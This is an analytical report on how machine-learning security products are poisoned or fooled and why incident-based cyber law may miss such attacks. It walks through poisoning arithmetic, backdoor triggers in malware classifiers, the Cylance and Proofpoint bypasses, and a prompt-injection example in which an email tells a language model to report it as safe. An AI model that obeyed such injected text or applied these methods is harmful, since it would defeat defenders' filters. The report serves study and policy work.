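# Model poisoning and algorithmic manipulation as regulatory problems for AI security systems

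## What the two attacks are and how incident-based law works

Model poisoning and algorithmic manipulation are two ways of defeating security software that relies on machine learning. In model poisoning, an attacker corrupts what the software learns. In algorithmic manipulation, the attacker leaves the software unchanged and sends it inputs that it will misclassify. Either can succeed without a break-in. This is a problem for regulators because much of the law on cyber attacks applies only once somebody has gained unauthorised access to a computer, damaged it, or caused an incident serious enough to report.

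In this report, an "AI security system" is any system that uses machine learning for tasks such as filtering spam, recognising malware (malicious programs), detecting intruders on a network or flagging fraudulent payments.

### How a security classifier learns and works

Most AI security systems contain a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate". The classifier learns its sorting rules from examples. The developer collects these examples, labels each one with its correct class, and turns it into a list of numbers, such as how often a certain word occurs in an email or which operating-system functions a program calls. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to minimize the loss function, which measures the mismatch between the model's answers and the labels.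 The developer tests the finished model on examples that were not used in training and deploys it if it does well enough. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two phases the training stage and the deployment stage.

In deployment, a mail filter turns each arriving message into the same kind of list of numbers, computes a score, and delivers or quarantines the message depending on whether the score passes a threshold. Some products send uncertain cases to a human analyst. A false negative lets an attack through, and a false positive blocks something harmless. Security work tolerates few of either. Vassilev and colleagues add that, for systems that look for anomalies, trying to keep both error rates low while also catching previously unknown attacks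 makes the model more open to an adversary.

Developers retrain AI security systems because threats change. The new training data often comes from where the system is used, such as emails that users receive and label, files that customers submit, and network traffic. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant because normal sensor readings drift over time. Attackers may therefore supply some of the data used to train the next version of a model.

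### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training. They distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

Model poisoning mostly arises in federated learning and in the supply chain. In federated learning, many participants each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the resulting updates to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant can send a corrupt update. In the supply chain, a company may build its product on a ready-made model that the supplier has tampered with. Many legal texts use "model poisoning" to mean the corruption of training data. Here, "model poisoning" and "data poisoning" keep their technical meanings, and "poisoning"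 alone covers both.

Attackers poison models for different purposes. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything until its owner can no longer use it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning adds behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, researchers have built backdoors into Android malware classifiers using triggers made from pieces of harmless software.

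An attacker can poison a model without controlling the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies a training example and someone else labels it. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classification as the realistic case, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where security companies pool suspicious samples. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label the file.

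By 2004, researchers had already shown that altering messages could get them past simple spam filters. The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms.

### What "algorithmic manipulation" means

That earlier trick belongs to the second kind of attack, which has no settled name in law. "Algorithmic manipulation" is a loose label, and NIST's glossary has no entry for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Purna Putra, 2025), a law-review article on automated cyber defence, mentions data poisoning and adversarial inputs but doesn't use the phrase. Kolt (2024), writing on the regulation of AI's wider risks, describes automated systems that manipulate the public's information environment, whereas in this attack the AI system is what gets manipulated. Computer scientists also speak of attackers "manipulating" training data, which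 is poisoning.

Here, "algorithmic manipulation" means only causing an unaltered model to make a wrong decision by choosing its inputs. The main forms are evasion and prompt injection.

In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input until the model misclassifies it. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. When the target is security software, modified malware must still run, and modified network traffic must still follow the network's rules. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which changes will help. Without the parameters, the attacker can submit variants and observe the model's outputs, which typically takes recent methods under a thousand attempts, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target, since inputs that fool one model often fool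 another.

Prompt injection affects systems that contain a large language model, which receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stretch of text. A developer might instruct the model to read incoming emails and report suspicious ones. If an email contains a sentence telling the model to report that email as safe, the model may do so. The attack is direct when the attacker is the system's user, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the system will read.

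Terminology is also unsettled for attacks on systems that look up documents when they answer. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts tampering with the stored documents as data poisoning. Under this report's definitions it is manipulation, because the model's parameters never change.

### The difference in symbols

Write D for the training data, a collection of pairs (x, y) in which x is an input and y its label. Write f(x; θ) for the answer that a model with parameters θ gives on input x, and L for the loss. Training selects the parameters with the lowest total loss on D:

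θ(D) = the θ that minimises Σ L(f(x; θ), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

A data poisoner adds a set of examples P. The developer, unaware of this, fits the model to D and P together and obtains θ(D ∪ P). The attacker has some aim A, perhaps the number of errors the model makes, or the chance that it lets one particular file through. The attack is then the problem:

choose P to maximise A(θ(D ∪ P))

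Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P, and the developer solves the inner one by training. The attacker only supplies data, while the developer's own training run changes the parameters, and this matters for the law as well as the mathematics. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the inner problem and sets θ, or part of an update to it, directly.

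In manipulation θ stays fixed. The attacker starts from an input x that the system would rightly block. Let S(x) be the set of variants of x that would still do the attacker's job. The attack is:

find x′ in S(x) such that f(x′; θ) = "harmless"

A backdoor attack combines poisoning with input manipulation. The attacker first uses P to tie a trigger t to some class, then adds t to an input. The model still answers correctly on x, but gives the answer the attacker wanted when t is added. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. They count as poisoning here because the trigger would do nothing without the change to θ.

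A simple spam filter illustrates the difference between the two attacks. Suppose it scores each word by the share of past messages containing that word that were spam, and "invoice" has appeared in 40 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, for a score of 0.8. To poison the filter, an attacker sends 150 harmless messages that mention an invoice. The recipients do not mark them as spam, so the filter records them as legitimate. At the next retraining, the score drops to 40 out of 200, or 0.2, and a fraudulent invoice is much more likely to get through. An attacker using manipulation would instead write "inv0ice", which the filter has no record of, while the score for "invoice" stays at 0.8.

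### Two branches of incident-based law

Incident-based cyber law applies once a defined event has occurred. Its criminal branch includes computer-crime statutes, which commonly make it an offence to enter a system without permission or to damage a system or its data. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does both. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, which drew on a July 2022 workshop of lawyers, officials, security specialists and machine-learning researchers, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) observe that many of the Act's provisions depend on unauthorised access, which many attacks on AI may not require. They also point to a provision that defines damage broadly, so an attack that involves no break-in may still fall under the Act.

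The other branch consists of reporting duties. These oblige an organisation to tell a regulator, or the people affected, about an event above a certain severity. The European Union's AI Act, its general regulation on artificial intelligence, contains an example. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, an incident is "serious" under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

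- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every item on that list is a consequence. A malware detector that has learned to let through one family of malicious files has not yet caused any of them, and may not until someone exploits the flaw. The American law firm Jeffer Mangels (2026) argues that existing legal regimes and methods of forensic investigation were not designed for such cases. Investigators of an ordinary breach ask what the intruder took, but with a corrupted model they have to ask what the attacker altered and how far the alteration has spread through what the model has learned.

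Some cyber law applies before an incident occurs. Musser and colleagues list US security requirements for health data, financial information, federal government systems and critical infrastructure. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, also claims the power to act against companies that fail to protect customers' data with "reasonable" measures, though the extent of that power is uncertain. But as of 2023, Musser and colleagues found no comprehensive statute that put clear cybersecurity obligations on the great majority of American companies. Whether a particular AI security system is covered by such a duty before an incident therefore depends on the sector and the country.

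### Anticipatory governance

People who want more law that applies before harm occurs often call it anticipatory governance. Here the term means duties, tests and institutions for addressing foreseeable risks in advance.

Anticipatory governance is older and broader than the current concern with AI. It comes from the social study of science, particularly the work of David Guston of Arizona State University and several colleagues, who developed it in the 2000s around American nanotechnology policy. The US government's nanotechnology programme spent roughly $25 million over ten years on two university centres to study the governance of the field while it was still forming, according to *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, an essay on anticipating new technologies. The article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the concept as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for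 managing new technologies "while such management is still possible". The capacity has three components: thinking through several plausible futures (foresight), bringing the public into the discussion while research is under way (engagement), and having social and natural scientists work together (integration).

Guston (2011), in a set of lecture slides titled *Anticipatory Governance*, traces "anticipate" to Latin words for taking possession beforehand, and denies that it is a synonym for "expect" or "foresee". On this view, a government anticipates a technology by acquiring the means to deal with it, whichever way it develops. Guston's list of means goes well beyond bans and includes licensing, liability rules, testing, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct and scientists' decisions in their own laboratories. The 2014 article answers several criticisms of the concept. Some critics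 doubted that the public knew enough about nanotechnology to contribute. Others held that social scientists who work so closely with a technology end up sharing the hubris surrounding it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, presented the idea to governments in a more official form in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The framework describes a shift from managing a technology's risks to "getting ahead" of its development. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (such as scanning for early signs of new technologies), engagement with stakeholders, agile regulation and international co-operation. Agile regulation includes testbeds, non-binding standards and codes, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Science ministers welcomed the framework in 2024, and the OECD's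 *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* reports applications to neurotechnology and public health. The framework is general guidance and creates no duty for the maker of a spam filter.

Legal writers on AI security have adopted the word "anticipatory" but less of the method behind it. Purna Putra calls the law on automated cyber defence largely reactive and fragmented and wants it to become anticipatory, but mentions poisoning only in passing. The original concept also fits poisoning imperfectly, because Guston and the OECD had in mind technologies whose effects nobody could yet describe, whereas researchers have published poisoning attacks on security software for twenty years. If something is missing, it is capacity in Guston's sense rather than foresight, meaning somebody with the duty and the means to check a model before it fails.

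### Why poisoning might escape the law

There are four reasons to suspect that incident-based law misses poisoning. They form a hypothesis, and the evidence for each is uneven.

In a poisoning attack, the victim takes in the attacker's data as part of normal operation. A spam filter has to receive mail, and a malware detector improves by collecting suspicious files. Hershkovitz writes that conventional cyber operations usually require access to a protected system, while poisoning exploits the ordinary ways organisations build AI, such as copying public datasets and reusing other people's models.

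Each step the attacker takes to get in may also be lawful. Sending an email or uploading a file to a sharing platform is not normally an offence. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content, so anyone who later downloads the dataset collects the attacker's material. This reason is weaker for model poisoning, because someone who alters the parameters on a company's server has probably had to get into the server, which the old law covers well.

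The attacker acts first, the developer retrains the model later, and the wrong decision may come months after that. A backdoor lets the attacker lengthen this delay at will. Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning, in which the planted behaviour stays inactive until a trigger or a crisis, so an adversary can prepare an effect long before it is useful.

Finally, targeted poisoning and backdoors may produce no visible event. If the attack is well made, the model keeps its accuracy on clean test data and passes its evaluation. Musser and colleagues also found that many security teams lack the machine learning expertise to recognise such an attack, and expected the problem to go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. Availability poisoning is easier to detect because it makes the model conspicuously worse, which usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

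Like poisoning, manipulation may involve no unauthorised access, because the input arrives by an open channel. But the wrong decision follows at once, and a log may record it. The decision often leads to a separate crime, as when malware that evaded a detector encrypts a hospital's files. The harder problem is defining what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses to make facial recognition more difficult, an everyday act that is also an input chosen to defeat a model.

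There are two reasons not to make too much of the hypothesis. Vassilev and colleagues judge that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and they document only a few real cases. Musser and colleagues think that malicious attacks on AI systems are probably already illegal under laws other than the hacking statutes. The gap therefore has to be measured case by case. This report does so with four questions, which it answers in a short paragraph at the end of each case.

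1. Was there unauthorised access? This covers entry into a system without permission, and use of a system beyond the permission given.
2. Was there damage in law? A model that decides worse than before has suffered harm in the everyday sense, but a statute may define damage more narrowly, or more widely.
3. Was there an event that someone could date and notice? Without one, an organisation has nothing to report and no moment from which a deadline could run.
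4. Did anyone have a duty beforehand? The duty might fall on the developer, the supplier of the data or the organisation that relied on the system, and it might consist in testing the model, checking the origin of its data or keeping records.

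## Spam and malware filters poisoned through the data they collect

An attacker can supply training data to a spam filter by sending mail, and to a malware detector by submitting files. Laboratory experiments since 2008 have measured how little data an attacker needs. Evidence from working products is more limited, but Google has described attempts to skew Gmail's filter, and Microsoft has described an attack that made its antivirus software block harmless programs on customers' computers.

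### Learning a false rule from true labels

Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The word "meeting" appears in 10 of the spam messages (1%) and 200 of the legitimate ones (20%). If the filter assumes that a new message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before it looks at the words ("equal priors"), the probability that a message containing "meeting" is spam is:

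0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

So the word is good evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker now sends 300 spam messages that contain it. The recipients mark them as spam, and the filter retrains. There are now 1,300 spam messages, of which 310 (23.8%) contain "meeting", and the probability becomes:

0.238 / (0.238 + 0.20) ≈ 0.544, or about 54%

The 300 messages really were spam, so someone checking the labels in this training set would find no errors. The spam makes an ordinary word look suspicious, and the filter begins to block legitimate mail. This is the reverse of the earlier "invoice" example, in which harmless messages made a spammer's word look safe.

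The effect on common words is limited. Even if nearly all spam contained "meeting", the word's score would only approach 1 / (1 + 0.20), or 83%, because a fifth of legitimate mail also contains it. Rare words are much easier to poison. If the name of a small company appears in 5 of the 1,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, the same 300 messages raise its score from zero to 98%.

### The SpamBayes experiments

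*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores words with the formula above, with a small adjustment for rarely seen words, then combines the most informative scores into one score for the message. It labels a message legitimate at 0.15 or less, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. The filter ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so "meeting" at 54% would drop out of the calculation and no longer help mark the message as legitimate.

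The researchers assumed an attacker who could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and whose messages the filter always learned as spam. They imagined an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. Their data came from a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on the archive of the energy company Enron with spam added.

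In the "dictionary attack", each message contained a vast number of ordinary words, which raised the spam scores of nearly all of them. With a vocabulary taken from internet newsgroups, 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter in that state. The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests. At 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an administrator who looked at message sizes would probably have noticed them.

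A second attack targeted one particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid could send the customer spam full of the competitor's company, product and staff names. In a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages changed the classification of 60% of the target messages when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the targets' words. The test was small, with 20 randomly chosen targets.

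The researchers also tested two defences. The first trained a small filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if including it caused many more errors. It caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. But it could not recognise the targeted attack, because the damage fell on a future email that was not in the test data. Testing before deployment therefore helps much more against availability poisoning than against targeted poisoning. The second let the filter move its thresholds as the scores shifted. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure".

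### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Spammers have also tried to poison Google's much larger filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey drawing on experience at Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly flag huge quantities of their own spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers controlled the labels on their messages. Nelson and colleagues had excluded such control from their SpamBayes attacks, but remarked that an attacker who could get messages learned as legitimate might achieve something more powerful by getting spam into people's inboxes.

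The attempts Bursztein reports are evidence that attackers try to poison commercial filters, but he does not report what effect they had. Gmail would be a difficult target because it combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations.

Bursztein recommends three safeguards:

- limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute
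- run each new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, and compare their decisions before switching
- keep a fixed, curated set of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before release

The first of these works only as well as the provider controls accounts. Bursztein also describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which would let one attacker pose as many users.

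Applying the four questions to the Gmail attempts gives few grounds for action under incident-based law. Any account holder may press the "not spam" button, so there was no unauthorised access unless the spammers used stolen accounts. Damage would be hard to show without evidence that the filter got worse. The campaigns did count as a datable event because they were large enough to stand out in Google's figures, although a smaller provider might have missed them. Bursztein presents the safeguards as good engineering and mentions no legal duty to adopt them.

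### Antivirus companies and shared samples

Antivirus companies depend on one another for data. Many use VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs each submitted file through dozens of antivirus products and shares the files and the results with security companies. This helps them keep up with the volume of new malware, but a company that trains its detector on these results can also learn another company's mistakes.

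The Russian company Kaspersky Lab demonstrated the problem in 2010. According to Reuters, it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that it uploaded 20 files, in a one-time experiment that it made public. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian competitor Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and told it that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the antivirus products did.

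Microsoft suffered an attack of this type in March 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes how Microsoft's antivirus software misidentified three harmless programs as malware, including the installer for a Brother printer. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft fixed them within eight hours. One day earlier, somebody had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. The system classified the files as malicious and generated a detection rule from them. Part of that rule matched the clean code in the files, so it also matched genuine software containing that code.

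Microsoft's system generated detection rules from examples, a simpler process than adjusting the parameters of a modern classifier. The attack still fits the definition of data poisoning, because the attacker supplied only examples and Microsoft's own software generated faulty rules from them.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides for the same talk, describes two waves of files. The first, from 6 March to 12 April, consisted of about 300 crafted files that nobody had seen in normal use. The second, about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April and nearly caused another false detection. Other companies passed these files on and wrote detections for them, which made the files look more credible each time. Two crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an institute that compares antivirus products, so a product could earn credit for detecting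 a file that threatened nobody. This matters for any proposal that relies on outside testers, since they may draw on the same polluted supply of files as the companies they test.

Microsoft responded by monitoring incoming data for anomalies and no longer treating a file as more suspect because other companies had flagged it. It also wanted companies that share samples to attest to where they got them, a basic form of provenance tracking.

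In August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had spent more than ten years, off and on, tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files. The two said that engineers altered copies of common software files to look infected, then submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal. By their account, the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013, and its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying. Nobody has established who was responsible for the attacks.

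Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when bad files from an unknown source caused it to misclassify legitimate software. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples, usually four a year for about four years, ending in early 2013. That timing fits the former employees' account, but it is also consistent with other culprits. An Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense, and Sharov doubted that Kaspersky would have attacked its rivals deliberately. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer incident, and the former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail. The allegation remains unproven, though the attack on Microsoft is well documented, whoever carried it out.

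The Microsoft attack produced the kind of event that incident-based law requires, because customers telephoned to complain and the company could date the errors to a particular day. However, the attacker used a public submission service and needed no unauthorised access. Harmless programs stopped working on customers' computers, which supports an argument for damage, though its strength depends on the wording of statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Kaspersky Lab was somewhat inconsistent about the law. It told Reuters that the legality of such acts was "at least questionable", but called them illegal in its published statement. None of these accounts mentions a duty to check samples beforehand. Microsoft did not pursue the attacker. Dennis Batchelder, its antimalware research director, told staff not to try to identify the culprit because the priority was to fix a system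 built on trust.

### The VirusTotal samples of 2020

A later case also involves VirusTotal, but with less evidence of harm. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists it as a real incident rather than an exercise by researchers. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all compiled at the same moment and with code that was between 74% and 98% similar. Somebody had used an automatic tool to turn one original into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, yet several companies began to classify them as that ransomware.

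MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family, but it names no attacker or motive. It also identifies no product that went on to make worse decisions about working software, so the case is better evidence of poisoned data than of a poisoned model. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case too, but as an ATLAS case study, so it is not independent confirmation. Uploading the files required no break-in, and the case was discovered only because analysts investigated an odd statistic. Without an identified victim, it is hard to say what anyone would have had to report, or who should have prevented the poisoning.

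### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Microsoft found its problem quickly because customers complained about false alarms. A backdoor is designed to cause no complaints until the attacker uses it. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested whether an attacker could plant one through shared samples alone. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for training. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it varies widely, so companies often take files from crowdsourced feeds.

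In the experiments, the researchers added a pattern, called the trigger, to harmless programs and put these into the training data, correctly labeled "harmless". The classifier learned to associate the trigger with harmless software, so it tended to let malware through when the researchers added the trigger to it.

The researchers chose triggers using a standard tool for explaining a model's decisions, which estimates how far each measured property of a file pushes the model towards "malicious" or "harmless". One strategy was to use properties on which the model had little evidence either way, so that a few poisoned files could sway it. Another was to use properties already typical of harmless software, so that the poisoned files blended in. Severi and colleagues report high success rates in several scenarios covering Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. In some, the attacker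 knew little about the model or had to keep the altered program working. The defences the researchers tried did not completely stop the attacks, particularly when the poisoned files resembled ordinary software.

These remain laboratory results on research datasets. A commercial company may mix in files its own staff have vetted, and a classifier of this type is often only the first of several layers of defence. But if someone poisoned a real product this way, the answers to the four questions would be worse than in any of the documented cases. There would be no unauthorised access and little identifiable damage before the attacker used the trigger. The first noticeable event would be an infection, which the victim might mistake for an ordinary missed detection. Any earlier protection would have to come from requiring the developer to know the origin of its samples.

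### Research in 2026

Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control the labels, because several independent antivirus products assign them. In 2026, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed in *Trust Under Siege* that an attacker can influence the labels by manipulating those products. They inserted a small, known piece of malicious material into harmless Android apps in a way that left it inactive when the apps ran. On average, 20 antivirus products then flagged an altered app, a number that researchers commonly accept as proof of malware. The usual methods of measuring an app do not cover the places where the material was inserted, so a training algorithm would receive what appeared to be a normal app with the label "malicious".

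Lan and colleagues tested the effects of poisoning on a dataset of 40,000 apps. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the detectors' performance fell by 15% at the low false-positive rates that a commercial product would need. Poisoning only 0.015% of the data, or six apps in 40,000, was enough to make a detector flag one chosen legitimate app while its general performance held up. An attacker could use this to damage a competitor's reputation, much as the contractor in the SpamBayes study wanted to block a rival's bid. Removing the poisoned samples was difficult, and some defences lowered performance more than would be acceptable in a working product.

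The researchers believe they are the first to identify this kind of attack. Microsoft's 2013 account describes something very similar, with clean files that carried fragments of detection patterns, but it concerned automatically written rules. Lan and colleagues' new contribution is to measure what such files do to machine-learning models. The risk they demonstrate falls on people who build detectors using other companies' verdicts as the truth. They do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main products on VirusTotal's results.

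Work on intrusion detection has concentrated on defence. *Adaptive AI-Driven Learning Architecture for Real Time Detection and Prevention* (Okanda and Muriithi, 2026) proposes a system for intrusion detection and threat intelligence, the information about current attacks that security teams share. The system looks for anomalies in incoming data, estimates the model's uncertainty, combines the votes of several models, and uses the results to update the models continuously. On benchmark data, it detected 89.1% of poisoning attacks and processed each input in less than five milliseconds. This speed is an advance because older defences often work offline, between training runs. But about one attack in nine got through, and benchmark attacks do not adapt to the defence as a determined opponent would. Continuous updating also leaves no natural pause in which an engineer can compare the new model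 with the old one, as Bursztein advises.

Since the SpamBayes experiments, researchers have found attacks that need far less data, although the 1% and 0.015% figures measure different aims and are not directly comparable. The record of real attacks has grown much less. The four main cases in Hershkovitz's 2026 primer on data poisoning are a Microsoft chatbot, public datasets including Wikipedia, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a study of drug dosing, none of which is a security product. This may be because attackers find it easier to evade a detector than to poison it. But the documented attacks came to light through customer complaints or unusual volumes of data, and a well-made backdoor would produce neither, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

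## Cylance and Proofpoint: security products fooled without being altered

In 2019, two groups of researchers got past commercial security products without changing them. One made Cylance's antivirus software rate known malware as harmless. The other worked out how to write emails that Proofpoint's spam filter would score favourably. Both are cases of algorithmic manipulation, and both led to entries in public registers of software vulnerabilities. They therefore show how far an existing institution can deal with such a weakness before a criminal uses it.

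### Cylance's antivirus engine

Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019 for $1.4 billion, relied on machine learning more heavily than its competitors. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), its engine examined about 4 million features of a file, such as size and structure, and had learned from about a billion files. It scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The company claimed it could detect malicious files two years before anyone wrote them.

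Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a company in Sydney, bought a copy and studied how it calculated its scores. They found that Cylance had given certain families of legitimate programs special treatment, apparently to stop the engine from flagging them by mistake. When they added material from one of these programs, a game, to a malicious file, the engine gave that material more weight than the malicious code, which was unchanged and still ran. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that crippled hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

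Figures for the overall success rate vary. Vice reports that about 84% of the modified files escaped detection in a test of ten prominent malware programs and 384 other malicious files. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* (2019) gives almost 90% for the 384 files and 100% for the ten programs. Cylance found 50% in its own tests. The researchers also ran modified malware on a machine protected by the product, which did not react to the malware's behavior.

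Ashkenazy went to Vice before contacting Cylance, so the company had no time to prepare a fix before the news came out on 18 July 2019. The researchers, however, withheld the name of the game. On 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) announced that it had changed the engine by adding controls to detect tampering with a file's features, adjusting the model to identify when some features carried too much weight, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company denied that the technique was a "universal bypass" and said it could bypass one of the product's several components in certain circumstances.

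The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software flaws, was less reassuring. Its note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) said that the patch should stop the specific attack, but that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT/CC inferred this from cases where researchers had fooled neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed users to the patch and to CERT/CC's additional workarounds.

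In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, had modified common malware using the researchers' technique and some others, and that the updated product had detected every variant. This is some evidence against CERT/CC's pessimism. But BlackBerry had requested the test and did not say how many files it covered. Trying known techniques is also easier than studying the new model from scratch, as Skylight Cyber had done with the old one.

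Skylight Cyber's researchers used a copy of the product they had bought, so they needed no unauthorised access to anyone else's computer. They did not alter the product in any way that would obviously count as damage. The case has a clear date only because they went public. An attacker who kept the method secret would have left some wrongly scored files in the product's logs and, eventually, infections. CERT/CC advised developers to test their models against known attacks and to keep using other methods of detection, but this advice created no duty.

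### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint's Email Protection wrote details of its spam scoring into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Two researchers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the scoring model. They studied the copy offline to learn what kind of email scored well, then wrote messages that got past the real filter. This substitute-model technique is discreet because the attacker can make any number of attempts on the copy without the vendor seeing them.

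The researchers presented their work at a security conference in 2019. On 30 March 2020, NIST added the flaw they had found to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws (*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020). The number comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a programme that gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique identifier so that vendors and security teams can be sure they mean the same one. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) call this the first exploited vulnerability in a machine-learning system to enter the database.

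Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged that all versions of Email Protection were affected but disputed how much it mattered. The copied engine detected only spam and had no role in blocking viruses. The score in the headers was an intermediate figure that the product did not use directly to block mail. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. A copy made from a batch of old scores would not capture these changes.

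Proofpoint's suggested remedies did not change the model. The company advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses at the outset, because other mail servers could otherwise return such messages to the sender with the scores attached. Customers could also turn off the score headers. These steps make the filter harder to copy, but they do nothing to stop emails that an attacker has already learned to write.

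The entry describes the flaw poorly. The product and version fields in the underlying MITRE record, *CVE-2019-20634*, contain only "n/a". The severity is 3.7 out of 10, the same as Proofpoint's own rating. That score is based on a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, so it reflects the leak of information about the model but not the malicious mail that gets through. NIST filed the weakness under "Incorrect Comparison", a class meant for programs that compare two things wrongly.

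The answers to the four questions resemble those for Cylance. The researchers read scores that the product sent out and then sent it emails, which mail systems are meant to receive. The filter kept working as before, so damage would be hard to show. A criminal who built a copy in private would cause no event that stood out, only some extra missed spam. As for duties, a setting keeps scores from leaking, but Proofpoint called it a best practice, which leaves the choice to the customer.

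### A vulnerability in a training method

Eleven days before the Proofpoint entry appeared, CERT/CC published a much more general warning, vulnerability note VU#425163. It concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence the inputs of a network trained this way can always make it misclassify something.

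In the notation used earlier, suppose the network gives input x the label y. The attacker chooses some other label y′ and looks for an input x′ such that:

distance between x and x′ < ε, and f(x′; θ) = y′

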